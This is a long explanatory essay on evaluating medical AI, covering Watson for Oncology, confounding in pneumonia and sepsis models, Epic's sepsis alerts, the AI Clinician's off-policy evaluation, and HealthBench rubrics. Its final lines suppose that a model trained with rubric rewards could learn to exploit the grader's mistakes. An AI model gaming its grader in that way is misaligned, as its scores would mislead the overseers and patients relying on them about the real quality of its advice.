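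The panel defined "acceptable" as complying with the hospital's own practices, so this was still a test of agreement, although a more careful one. The researchers also counted all 166 identical pairs as acceptable without showing them to the panel. That was generous, because the panel rejected the hospital doctors' treatment in 47 of the 147 pairs it saw. Some of those treatments were probably out of date by then, since the panel met in 2019 and the patients were treated in 2017 and 2018. In one rectal cancer case, the panel considered both Watson's advice and the hospital's treatment obsolete. Watson and the doctors could easily have agreed on outdated treatments in some of the 166 identical pairs too.

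Tian and colleagues found that patients in Qingdao whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the other patients. After they adjusted for cancer stage and two tumour features, the death rate in the matching group was still 63% lower. The researchers took this as support for Watson's safety and effectiveness.

Their data do not support that conclusion. Doctors entered the patients' details into Watson only afterwards, so it did not influence anyone's treatment. The two groups also differed from the start. In the matching group, 21% of patients had early cancers (stage I or II), compared with 8% in the other group. Adjusting for stage accounts for some of this difference, but not for everything that leads a doctor to choose an unusual treatment. For example, six patients in the other group took apatinib, a drug with proven benefit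 mainly after two earlier treatments have failed. Patients who need a third treatment tend to die sooner, regardless of whether it matches Watson's recommendation.

The result is even harder to explain because 55 of the 107 patients whose treatment did not match Watson's advice received SOX, which Tian and colleagues regard as similarly effective to the treatments Watson offered. If they are right, Watson's advice would not have helped those 55 patients, and the survival gap must come largely from the other 52 or from differences in how ill the patients were.

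A trial could have settled the question by randomly giving some hospitals or doctors access to Watson and following their patients. In the closest study that Suwanvecho and colleagues cite, a tumour board used Watson for high-risk breast cancer and changed 5% of its decisions. The board also followed guidelines more often, but that does not show whether patients lived longer. Norden, the executive who compared Watson to a parachute, publicly dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a trial before selling it, but in his June 2017 presentation he warned colleagues that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best" and might seriously harm the business.

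### What became of the product

By August 2018, more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had ended or cut back cancer projects that used Watson, according to a Wall Street Journal count quoted in Healthcare IT News' *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*. Kelly replied that such reports distorted the facts. He said in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018) that IBM's cancer tools had reached 84,000 patients and were used at 230 hospitals and health organisations. Those figures cover three tools, and his two detailed examples of success both came from Watson for Genomics, which analyses mutations in tumours.

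In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. Ridley (2022) reported in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* that IBM kept the core Watson technology. The business IBM sold now operates as Merative, according to Imaging Technology News.

### Five possible causes

Jana Eggers, who ran an AI company, asked STAT why anyone would make up cancer patients when real ones were available. The invented patients were an obvious explanation for Watson's problems, but Watson was also trained on few cases by a few experts, all from one hospital, and was updated slowly.

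Training Watson on invented patients could explain dangerous gaps in the cases it learned from. A doctor focused on lung cancer may not think to invent a patient who is also bleeding, but a large enough collection of real charts would probably include such patients. Using real cases would not have removed the influence of the doctors' preferences, though, if the same doctors had supplied the answers.

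Because only one or two doctors trained Watson on each cancer, one doctor's unusual views could become its advice. Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine, told STAT that users believed they were getting the consensus of all MSK's experts when they were getting that of a small subset. The departures from national guidelines may have reflected the views of those few doctors or the practice of the whole hospital. Asking ten other MSK oncologists to label the same cases would have distinguished the two explanations.

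Reliance on one hospital probably explains much of the disagreement abroad, including the absence of SOX and the treatments that Korean insurance did not cover. It cannot explain the bevacizumab error, because the warning about bleeding also applies in New York. Having too few cases might explain that error, but ten times as many cases from the same doctors would have taught Watson their preferences more thoroughly, including any that were wrong. Slow updates would have made the advice worse over time whether the patients were real or invented.

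Norden suggested either using more cases, with a statistician setting the minimum, or starting from national guidelines, adapting them to each country and marking where MSK's practice differed. Either change might have improved Watson, but each would have altered several things at once, whereas the Leeds team had changed only one. IBM may have made some comparison of this kind in 2014, when it replaced historical cases with hypothetical ones, but MSK's account of that decision contains only general reasons and no test results.

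## Pneumonia and sepsis models trained on what happened to patients

Unlike Watson for Oncology, the models trained in a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh learned from whether patients lived or died. Some of them learned that people with pneumonia are less likely to die if they also have asthma.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models meant to help identify people with pneumonia whom doctors could safely treat at home. The researchers used the records of 14,199 adults in 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died there. They trained the models on 9,847 of these patients to predict death from findings such as age, blood pressure and chest X-rays, and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

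One of the methods produced if-then rules like MYCIN's, but derived them from patient records instead of from specialists. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors have good reason to believe that asthma raises the risk. The pattern in the records was real, though, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

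The asthma rule does not appear in the 1997 paper or in Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues' *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), which describes the rule-learning method. Caruana, a member of the original team, reported it two decades later. A new model trained on the same 14,199 patients showed the same pattern, so the finding does not depend on anyone's memory. The explanation is less certain, because none of the three papers reports how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care.

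### What following the rule would cost

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia die with intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 10% of other pneumonia patients die on ordinary wards. The hospital sends every asthmatic patient to intensive care, so its records include the 5% and 10% death rates but not the 20%. A model trained on these records ranks asthmatic patients as lower risk than the others. If the hospital follows the model and sends 100 asthmatic patients home, 20 die instead of 5.

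This is confounding by indication, and more data from the same hospital would not fix it. A million records would only make the 5% figure more precise. In Pittsburgh, the neural network's error rate did not improve noticeably after about 3,000 training cases. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem either, because those patients received the same care, and a model that had learned the asthma rule would score better than one that hadn't.

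Statistical adjustment also fails here, because it compares similar patients who did and did not get a treatment, and in the example every asthmatic patient got intensive care. In real hospitals a few probably would not get it, but doctors would have picked the mildest cases, which would again make asthma look safe.

An expert who invented a patient with pneumonia and asthma would have labelled the case "admit". The expert might not have known whether the risk at home was 12% or 20%, and guesses at frequencies had doubled the Leeds program's errors. But the decision to admit requires knowing only that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, which is common medical knowledge.

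The Pittsburgh researchers knew that their data had this kind of weakness. Cooper and colleagues wrote that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They said the ideal database would come from a trial that assigned patients to hospital or home at random, but that such a trial would be unethical because some severely ill patients would be treated at home. They planned instead to build models from another study's records, which included both patients treated in hospital and patients treated at home.

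The records also didn't match what doctors knew when they made the decision. For each finding, the database held the most abnormal value from the patient's first 48 hours in hospital, but a doctor in the emergency department has to decide before most of those hours have passed. If a patient got worse overnight, the model would therefore have used more abnormal values than the admitting doctor had seen.

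### How a readable model exposed the problem

The neural networks were the most accurate models. On one pneumonia dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each finding a weight and adds up the weights. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, they led by only about 0.02. The team still rejected the neural networks for use on patients and chose logistic regression.

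The researchers made this choice because they could not see what else the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive especially aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem alone, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining the network without asthmatic patients. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative number that anyone could find and change.

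By 2015 the trade-off between accuracy and readability had become less severe, at least for data of this kind. Caruana and colleagues used a model with a separate curve for each finding, which shows how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and a few terms for pairs of findings. The model adds these together to get the probability of death. On the 14,199 patients it scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and the much less readable random forests (0.846).

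The curves clearly showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed the effects of chronic lung disease and chest pain in the 1990s. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk, says the old neural network had probably learned the same thing about chest pain and heart disease. The rule-based method had produced no rules about them, so the team had no warning. This is good evidence that the team was right to worry about patterns it couldn't see in the network.

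Other curves reflected record-keeping habits. The database stored a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients because it used zero for both normal and missing values. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Predicted risk also jumped at about ages 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, and the second might reflect doctors treating the very old differently, but Caruana and colleagues could not rule out flaws in the model.

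Someone still has to decide what the corrected curve should be. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), the researchers removed the effect of asthma and smoothed the rise in risk for patients in their mid-80s. They called the asthma edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the predicted risk. No one can determine from the records how far to raise it. Such an edit is in effect an expert label added to a model that otherwise learned from outcomes.

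Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) described the unedited model as correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. It becomes dangerous when doctors use it to decide who gets that care.

### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

The Pittsburgh researchers' models predicted death, the outcome the researchers cared about, but many health models predict a proxy instead. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program, which did not use race as an input, predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the theory that sicker people cost more.

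Sicker patients cost more on average, but cost also depends on whether people get care. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the program gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of enrolled patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

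The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test against its own labels would have shown little wrong. To find the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare its scores with the patients' health. They also trained new models on the same data with different labels. The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

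A count of diagnosed conditions is still a proxy, but a better one than cost, and the researchers found it in data the health system already had. The developers could also have asked a few doctors to write cases and say which patients needed extra help. The doctors might have had prejudices of their own, but they would have been judging need, probably by how ill each patient was.

A related mistake is to treat what doctors did as what patients needed. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, describes an early model that used the first 24 hours of data from 3,014 intensive care patients to predict their fluid needs on the second day, and was right 77.8% of the time. "Needs" probably meant the fluid that doctors went on to give. If so, the model could score well by predicting too much fluid whenever doctors gave too much.

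### Epic's sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It can kill within days, so doctors want to catch it early, but no single test can diagnose it. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, sold a model that gave each patient a regularly updated sepsis score. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

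Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, the model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

| At the alert level the researchers tested | Hospital stays |
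|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 6,971 |
| Alert, and the patient had sepsis | 843 |
| Alert, sepsis, and doctors had not given timely antibiotics | 183 |
| Sepsis, but no alert | 1,709 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The third row matters most, because an alert is most useful when doctors haven't already acted. The model raised 38 alerts for each patient with sepsis it flagged whose doctors hadn't already acted. Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. A different alert threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUROC, which covers all possible thresholds.

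Distribution shift may explain part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Another likely cause is that the model was partly detecting doctors' suspicions. A doctor who orders antibiotics or a blood culture often already suspects infection, and the order goes into the record. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), also from Michigan, examined about 77,000 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.62 for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but about 0.5, no better than guessing, for scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting it.

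Epic's original sepsis model had learned from hundreds of thousands of real patients, far more than Watson's doctors could have invented, but its advice was of little use in Michigan. In 2022 STAT reported that Epic was revising the model to use a more standard definition of sepsis, rely less on antibiotic orders and train on each hospital's own patients.

### Predictions that make themselves true

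Once doctors act on a model's predictions, those predictions affect the outcomes. Doctors' own predictions can also affect outcomes, as when doctors withdrew life support in the cardiac arrest study by Shen and colleagues. A model can have this effect on many more patients, and its accuracy can rise as a result.

In another invented example, a hospital gives intensive treatment to 200 patients, half of them frail. Sixty of the 100 frail patients die, as do 20 of the other 100. A model learns to classify frail patients as high-risk. The hospital is short of beds, so it stops giving frail patients intensive treatment on the grounds that most will die anyway, and their death rate rises from 60 to 90 in every 100.

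| | Deaths per 100 frail patients | Deaths per 100 others | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hospital uses the model | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Afterwards | 90 | 20 | 0.85 |

The model has caused 30 extra deaths, and it now looks better at predicting who will die. If the developers retrain it on the new records, it will learn that 90% of frail patients die, and the hospital will have even more reason to withhold treatment.

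In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved that this can happen for a whole class of models, and that good discrimination after deployment does not show that a model is safe. They also showed that if a model is well calibrated (its predicted risks match the rates that actually occur) both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed anyone's outcome, because any change would have made its old predictions no longer fit.

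The opposite problem is less harmful to patients but confusing for developers. If a model correctly warns that a patient will probably die, and doctors respond with a better treatment and the patient lives, the data will show the prediction as wrong. Hospitals that monitor a model only by its accuracy could therefore keep a harmful model and discard a useful one.

### The AI Clinician

Predicting which patients will die gives doctors only indirect guidance on treatment. The AI Clinician, developed mainly at Imperial College London, recommends doses for people with sepsis in intensive care. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It covers intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Doctors disagree widely about how much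 of each to give and when.

The team used reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston hospital. Nobody could let a program experiment on people with sepsis, so it had to learn from what doctors had already tried. The method has four parts:

- **States.** The researchers cut each patient's record into four-hour blocks, each with 48 measurements and other details. A program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar ones, and each group is a state.
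- **Actions.** There are five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors, including none, which makes 25 combinations.
- **Transitions.** For each state and action, the researchers counted how often patients moved to each other state over the next four hours. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
- **Reward.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned +100, and a patient who died earned −100.

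The program then calculated which action in each state leads to the highest expected reward over the whole course of treatment. The full set of these choices is called a policy. A fluid dose that raises blood pressure today but damages the lungs next week should get a low value, because the reward depends on survival.

This reward avoids the proxy problem. Critics thought it should also have included short-term goals, such as keeping blood pressure up. The team's reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), cited trials in which treatments improved such measurements but patients did worse. CAST is an extreme example of this.

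The team tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. For these patients, the reward depended on survival in hospital because the 90-day result was not available. The estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI's policy. The scale runs from −100 (everyone dies) to +100 (everyone lives), so these values correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%, ignoring a small discount for later rewards.

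A fall that large would be very surprising. According to the 2018 paper, attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. On average, the AI recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. CLOVERS, a randomised trial of 1,563 patients published in 2023, compared a strategy of less fluid and earlier vasopressors with one of more fluid. By day 90, 14.0% of patients in the first group and 14.9% in the second had died before going home, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial did not test the AI's policy, which varies the doses from patient to patient, but it makes the estimated benefit hard to believe.

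### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

The estimate came from off-policy evaluation, which uses data gathered under one policy to estimate the results of another. This version, weighted importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors did what the AI would have done. For each decision, it divides the chance that the AI would choose the treatment the patient received by the chance that doctors would. It then multiplies these ratios over the whole stay to get the patient's weight in the average.

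Suppose that in some state, doctors choose dose A 20% of the time and dose B 50% of the time, and the AI recommends A. The researchers had the AI's policy choose the recommended action 99% of the time and split the other 1% among the remaining 24 actions, so that no weight was exactly zero. A patient who got A then has a ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.20, or 4.95, while a patient who got B has a ratio of about 0.0004 ÷ 0.50, or 0.0008. After a single decision, the first patient counts roughly 6,000 times as much as the second.

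Patients in the Boston data had about 14 such decisions on average. If doctors agreed with the AI half the time, independently at each decision, only one patient in about 16,000, or about five of the 79,073, would match it at every decision. In reality, agreement clusters in certain patients, so more would match, but they would not be typical.

Researchers measure the problem with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If one patient in 100 has a weight of 90 and the other 99 have weights of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 1.2. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports an effective sample size of only a few dozen for another sepsis policy, which was evaluated on 3,855 patients. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper, which concludes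 that learning from records is most reliable for refining what doctors already do, because a policy close to current practice matches the treatment that more patients received.

The original paper compared 500 versions of its model with the doctors' treatment and with a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that the no-treatment policy scored higher than the doctors did in most versions. They argued that the scoring method drops the hard cases. When a doctor correctly treats a patient who dies anyway, the death lowers the doctors' score, but it hardly affects the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

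The developers replied that the no-drug score was meaningless because the method could evaluate that policy only on patients who had received no drugs, and those patients were the healthiest. They argued that their own policy avoided this bias because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. But the program chose its doses mainly from the table of transitions rather than from this scoring method, so the doses provide little evidence about whether the score is biased. The AI's policy was also scored on patients whose doctors agreed with it, and nobody knows how different those patients were from the rest.

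Other parts of the critique are weaker. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. They used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and divided the records into one-hour blocks instead of four-hour ones. The developers reasonably answered that this was a different model and that the example was a single chosen patient, but they conceded that four-hour blocks are coarse. If a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one block, the record may show a patient with normal pressure receiving a vasopressor.

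As further evidence for the AI, the 2018 paper reported that patients who received roughly the doses it suggested had the lowest death rate. This comparison has the same flaw as the similar one in the study of Watson in Qingdao. Patients received close to the suggested vasopressor dose 58% of the time, but they received any vasopressor only 17% of the time. So at least 41% of the time, the AI suggested no vasopressor and the doctor gave none. Patients who need no vasopressor are less ill, and they would have had a low death rate whatever the AI suggested.

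As precautions, the developers left out patients whose treatment seemed to have been withdrawn and limited the AI to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, the recommended action was one that doctors had chosen more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 it was rarer, so there was less evidence for it. The team also simulated patients under the doctors' own policy and got a death rate of 22.5%, the same as in the records. This shows that the model can reproduce what happened, but not that it can predict what would happen under different treatment.

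### From records to trials

When blood pressure stays dangerously low in sepsis, doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second one, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to learn when to add vasopressin (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, *JAMA*, 2025). They then tested the rule on about 10,800 other patients, most of them from 227 other American hospitals.

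The rule would have recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have recommended starting the drug earlier, at lower doses of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment resembled the rule's recommendations had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (margin of error 9% to 27% lower).

Tiny weights are less of a problem here than they were with 25 combinations of doses, because the only choice is whether to start now or wait. Confounding is still a problem, since doctors who add vasopressin early may work in better-staffed units or respond faster in general. The rule would also nearly triple the use of vasopressin, which goes well beyond refining current practice.

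Earlier randomised trials give some reason for caution. VASST (2008) and VANISH (2016) compared vasopressin with norepinephrine in nearly 1,200 patients in total and found no clear reduction in deaths. VANISH, led by Anthony Gordon of the AI Clinician team, started treatment within six hours of the onset of shock. Neither trial tested this rule, which adds vasopressin to norepinephrine at a time that depends on the patient's condition, so the rule could still be right. A trial that randomly assigns patients to the rule or to usual care could test it.

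The AI Clinician's developers have always said it needed such a trial. In *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London announced plans to test it in British hospitals, and in a 2019 reply the team called it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* later used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect what doctors prescribe. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) relied on a retrospective evaluation and a survey. Neither the AI Clinician nor the vasopressin rule seems to have had a randomised trial that measured whether patients survived.

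### What developers can do about it

The most direct way to solve confounding is to train a model on data from patients whose treatments were assigned at random. A hospital can ethically randomise treatment where doctors are unsure what works best, as they are about fluids in sepsis, but it could not do so for asthmatic patients with pneumonia.

Hospitals can also randomise who uses the tool instead of who gets the treatment. Cooper and colleagues proposed giving the pneumonia model to some doctors and not others, then checking whether more patients stayed home without more deaths. No doctor would have to send home a patient who seemed to need a bed. Arabi and colleagues (2024) ran a similar trial of simple electronic sepsis alerts on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia, which began using them in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of death within 90 days was about 15% lower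 with the alerts. The alerts used a short published score rather than a model trained on the hospitals' records, so the trial supports this way of testing more than it supports machine learning.

When randomisation is impossible, developers can adjust for the causes of treatment. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that a pneumonia model would probably learn that asthma itself raises risk if it included the missing factor, presumably the extra care that asthmatic patients receive. The model would need enough records of asthmatic patients who did not get that care. Developers can check this before training by counting how many patients of each kind received each treatment. Where the count is close to zero, the records can't show how the treatment affects those patients, and an expert's judgement may be the only label available.

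Expert review of what a model has learned takes fewer resources, and it caught the asthma rule. It works only if experts can understand the model and their knowledge is more reliable than the data. A reader of the pneumonia curves could recognise the asthma effect at once, but the effect of chronic lung disease was harder to judge, and Caruana and colleagues wanted further investigation before changing that part of the model. Experts can also remove a true finding. If a model in 1988 had learned from good data that flecainide raises the death rate after a heart attack, many cardiologists would have attributed the finding to confounding by indication and removed it.

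## HealthBench and training medical language models on physician-written standards

Doctors could check the pneumonia model because it produced a curve for each finding. A language model that answers medical questions in prose is harder to inspect, and its developers rarely learn what happened to the people it advised. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache usually reads the answer and leaves without reporting what happened next. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

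In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test that scores answers to health questions against lists of criteria written by physicians. Other developers have since used the same lists for training.

### How an answer gets its score

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the conversations came from synthetic generation and from people trying to get models to make mistakes. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, describe them as largely model-generated, so most are hypothetical cases. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for the conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

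Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. A language model, usually GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total.

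In this invented example, a mother writes on a Saturday that her eleven-year-old daughter has had belly pain since Friday night. The pain is now low on the right side, and the girl won't eat. The mother asks whether a painkiller is enough until Monday. One model's reply is two plain sentences saying that it could be appendicitis and that a doctor should examine the girl today, while another model's reply is a page long.

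| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the pain could be appendicitis | +8 | Met | Met |
| Advises having the girl examined today | +10 | Met | Met |
| Asks about fever and vomiting | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Lists signs that mean going to hospital at once | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that nobody can diagnose her from a message | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Uses words a parent will understand | +3 | Met | Met |
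| Says she can wait until Monday if a painkiller helps | −9 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | **out of 36** | **21 (58%)** | **27 (75%)** |

The long answer scores higher even though one of its sentences could leave the girl at home with a burst appendix. Raising the penalty for that sentence to 10 points, the most HealthBench allows, would only lower the answer's score to 72%. Because HealthBench adds up points, thoroughness elsewhere in an answer can offset a dangerous mistake.

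The total also combines different qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. In September 2026 Agnoli and colleagues collected the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results for 3,474 HealthBench questions. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, but 54.2% of those for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness, so the total does not mean that 62% of the advice was wrong. More worryingly, among the overviews whose rubrics named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% contained such a claim.

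### How far the graders agree

OpenAI checked the grader against physicians, who judged whether answers met 34 general criteria that recur across conversations. On a random sample of these judgements, Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians had a macro-F1 score of 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians' agreement with one another. Perfect agreement scores 1, and guessing "met" as often as physicians do scores about 0.5. GPT-4.1 is therefore a fair substitute for one physician on the general criteria, but the check did not cover the many criteria specific to one conversation.

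Physicians often disagreed, though. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician judgements and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Most cases had two graders. If each had said "met" at random 77% of the time, which was the overall rate, they would have split on about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

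Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement did not come from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Missing or ambiguous information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

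### Scores since 2025

In 2025, OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. In April 2026 it released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, with 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with consultations, paperwork or research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the conversations came from physicians looking for weaknesses in models. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

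In China, physicians also did badly on a test of physicians' standards. Zheng and colleagues built a test of 2,500 cases, each with 30 criteria, and had physicians answer 285 of them. The physicians' answers met an average of 10.2 criteria. The 11 models met 40% to 52%, or about 12 to 16 criteria, even though the researchers had removed cases on which earlier models scored above 50%. The comparison is rough because physicians graded the physicians' answers and GPT-5.1 graded the models' answers.

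One explanation is that a rubric lists everything a good answer might include, and a busy doctor leaves much of it out. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because a panel of physicians also rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above other physicians' answers in a direct comparison that did not depend on a checklist. However, OpenAI chose the questions and ran the comparison.

The criteria themselves have flaws. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, looked at criteria in HealthBench Professional that give full points for "at least one of the following". When they split these into separate criteria and divided the points among them, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 percentage points. Splitting criteria that require "all of the following" raised scores, because it allowed partial credit. With both kinds split, overall scores fell by no more than about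 three points and the ranking of six models stayed the same, so comparisons between models seem more reliable than the scores themselves.

Newer tests extend the method. MentalHealthBench has 1,215 mental health conversations in 11 languages, and 39% of its criteria are penalties. PhysicianBench has 100 tasks that models carry out in electronic health records. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a program checks part of the work by inspecting the record afterwards. This check is closer to an outcome label, but it measures the state of the record, not of the patient.

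### What a rubric measures and what an outcome measures

As MYCIN's developers argued, advice can be right even if later events make it look wrong. If the girl's appendix turned out to be normal, a system trained on that outcome would treat the advice to have her examined as a false alarm, but the advice would still earn full points under a physician's criterion.

Physicians can also write criteria for qualities that hospital records rarely capture, such as whether an answer admits that the evidence is weak, asks for a missing fact, suits a worried parent or a specialist, and explains which symptoms mean someone should see a doctor. Patients need all of this from an adviser, and records of who recovered would be a poor way to teach it.

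But a rubric does not show whether the mother understood the answer, followed it or benefited from it. A criterion about plain language records a grader's opinion that a parent would understand, and checking that opinion requires a test with real users.

Outcomes would be particularly useful for deciding when to refer a patient. Physicians disagreed on 25.8% of the judgements about emergency referrals, compared with 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty. The decision to send someone to hospital depends partly on how many people with the same symptoms turn out to be seriously ill. Hospitals can count those cases, and the clinicians at Leeds estimated such frequencies badly.

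Like Watson for Oncology's green label, HealthBench's points don't show how good the evidence is. *GAPS* (2025) proposes a rival test built from guidelines and objects that HealthBench has no formal link to medicine's evidence hierarchy.

### Using the score as a reward

A rubric score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If the mother's question were in the training set, the reward would push the model towards the long answer with the dangerous sentence.

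Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried this at Scale AI with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, a grader checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the points earned divided by the points available. In the version that worked best, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. To compare kinds of training, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

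| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| A grader's mark from 1 to 10, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| A grader's mark based on comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

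Physicians' rubrics beat marks given without guidance by 11 points, but a reference answer alone accounted for eight of those points. Models given a reference answer also wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' own. This suggests that physicians' knowledge helps, but that physicians may not need to write every criterion themselves.

The experiment is close to the comparison IBM could have made for Watson, because the researchers trained the same model in several ways. However, the test used the same physicians' standards as some of the training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) also split the benchmark this way, using 4,000 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 for testing. A high score after such training mainly shows agreement with HealthBench's physicians.

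### Learning to please the grader

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in both training and testing. If the model had learned to exploit that grader's mistakes, its test score would have risen too.

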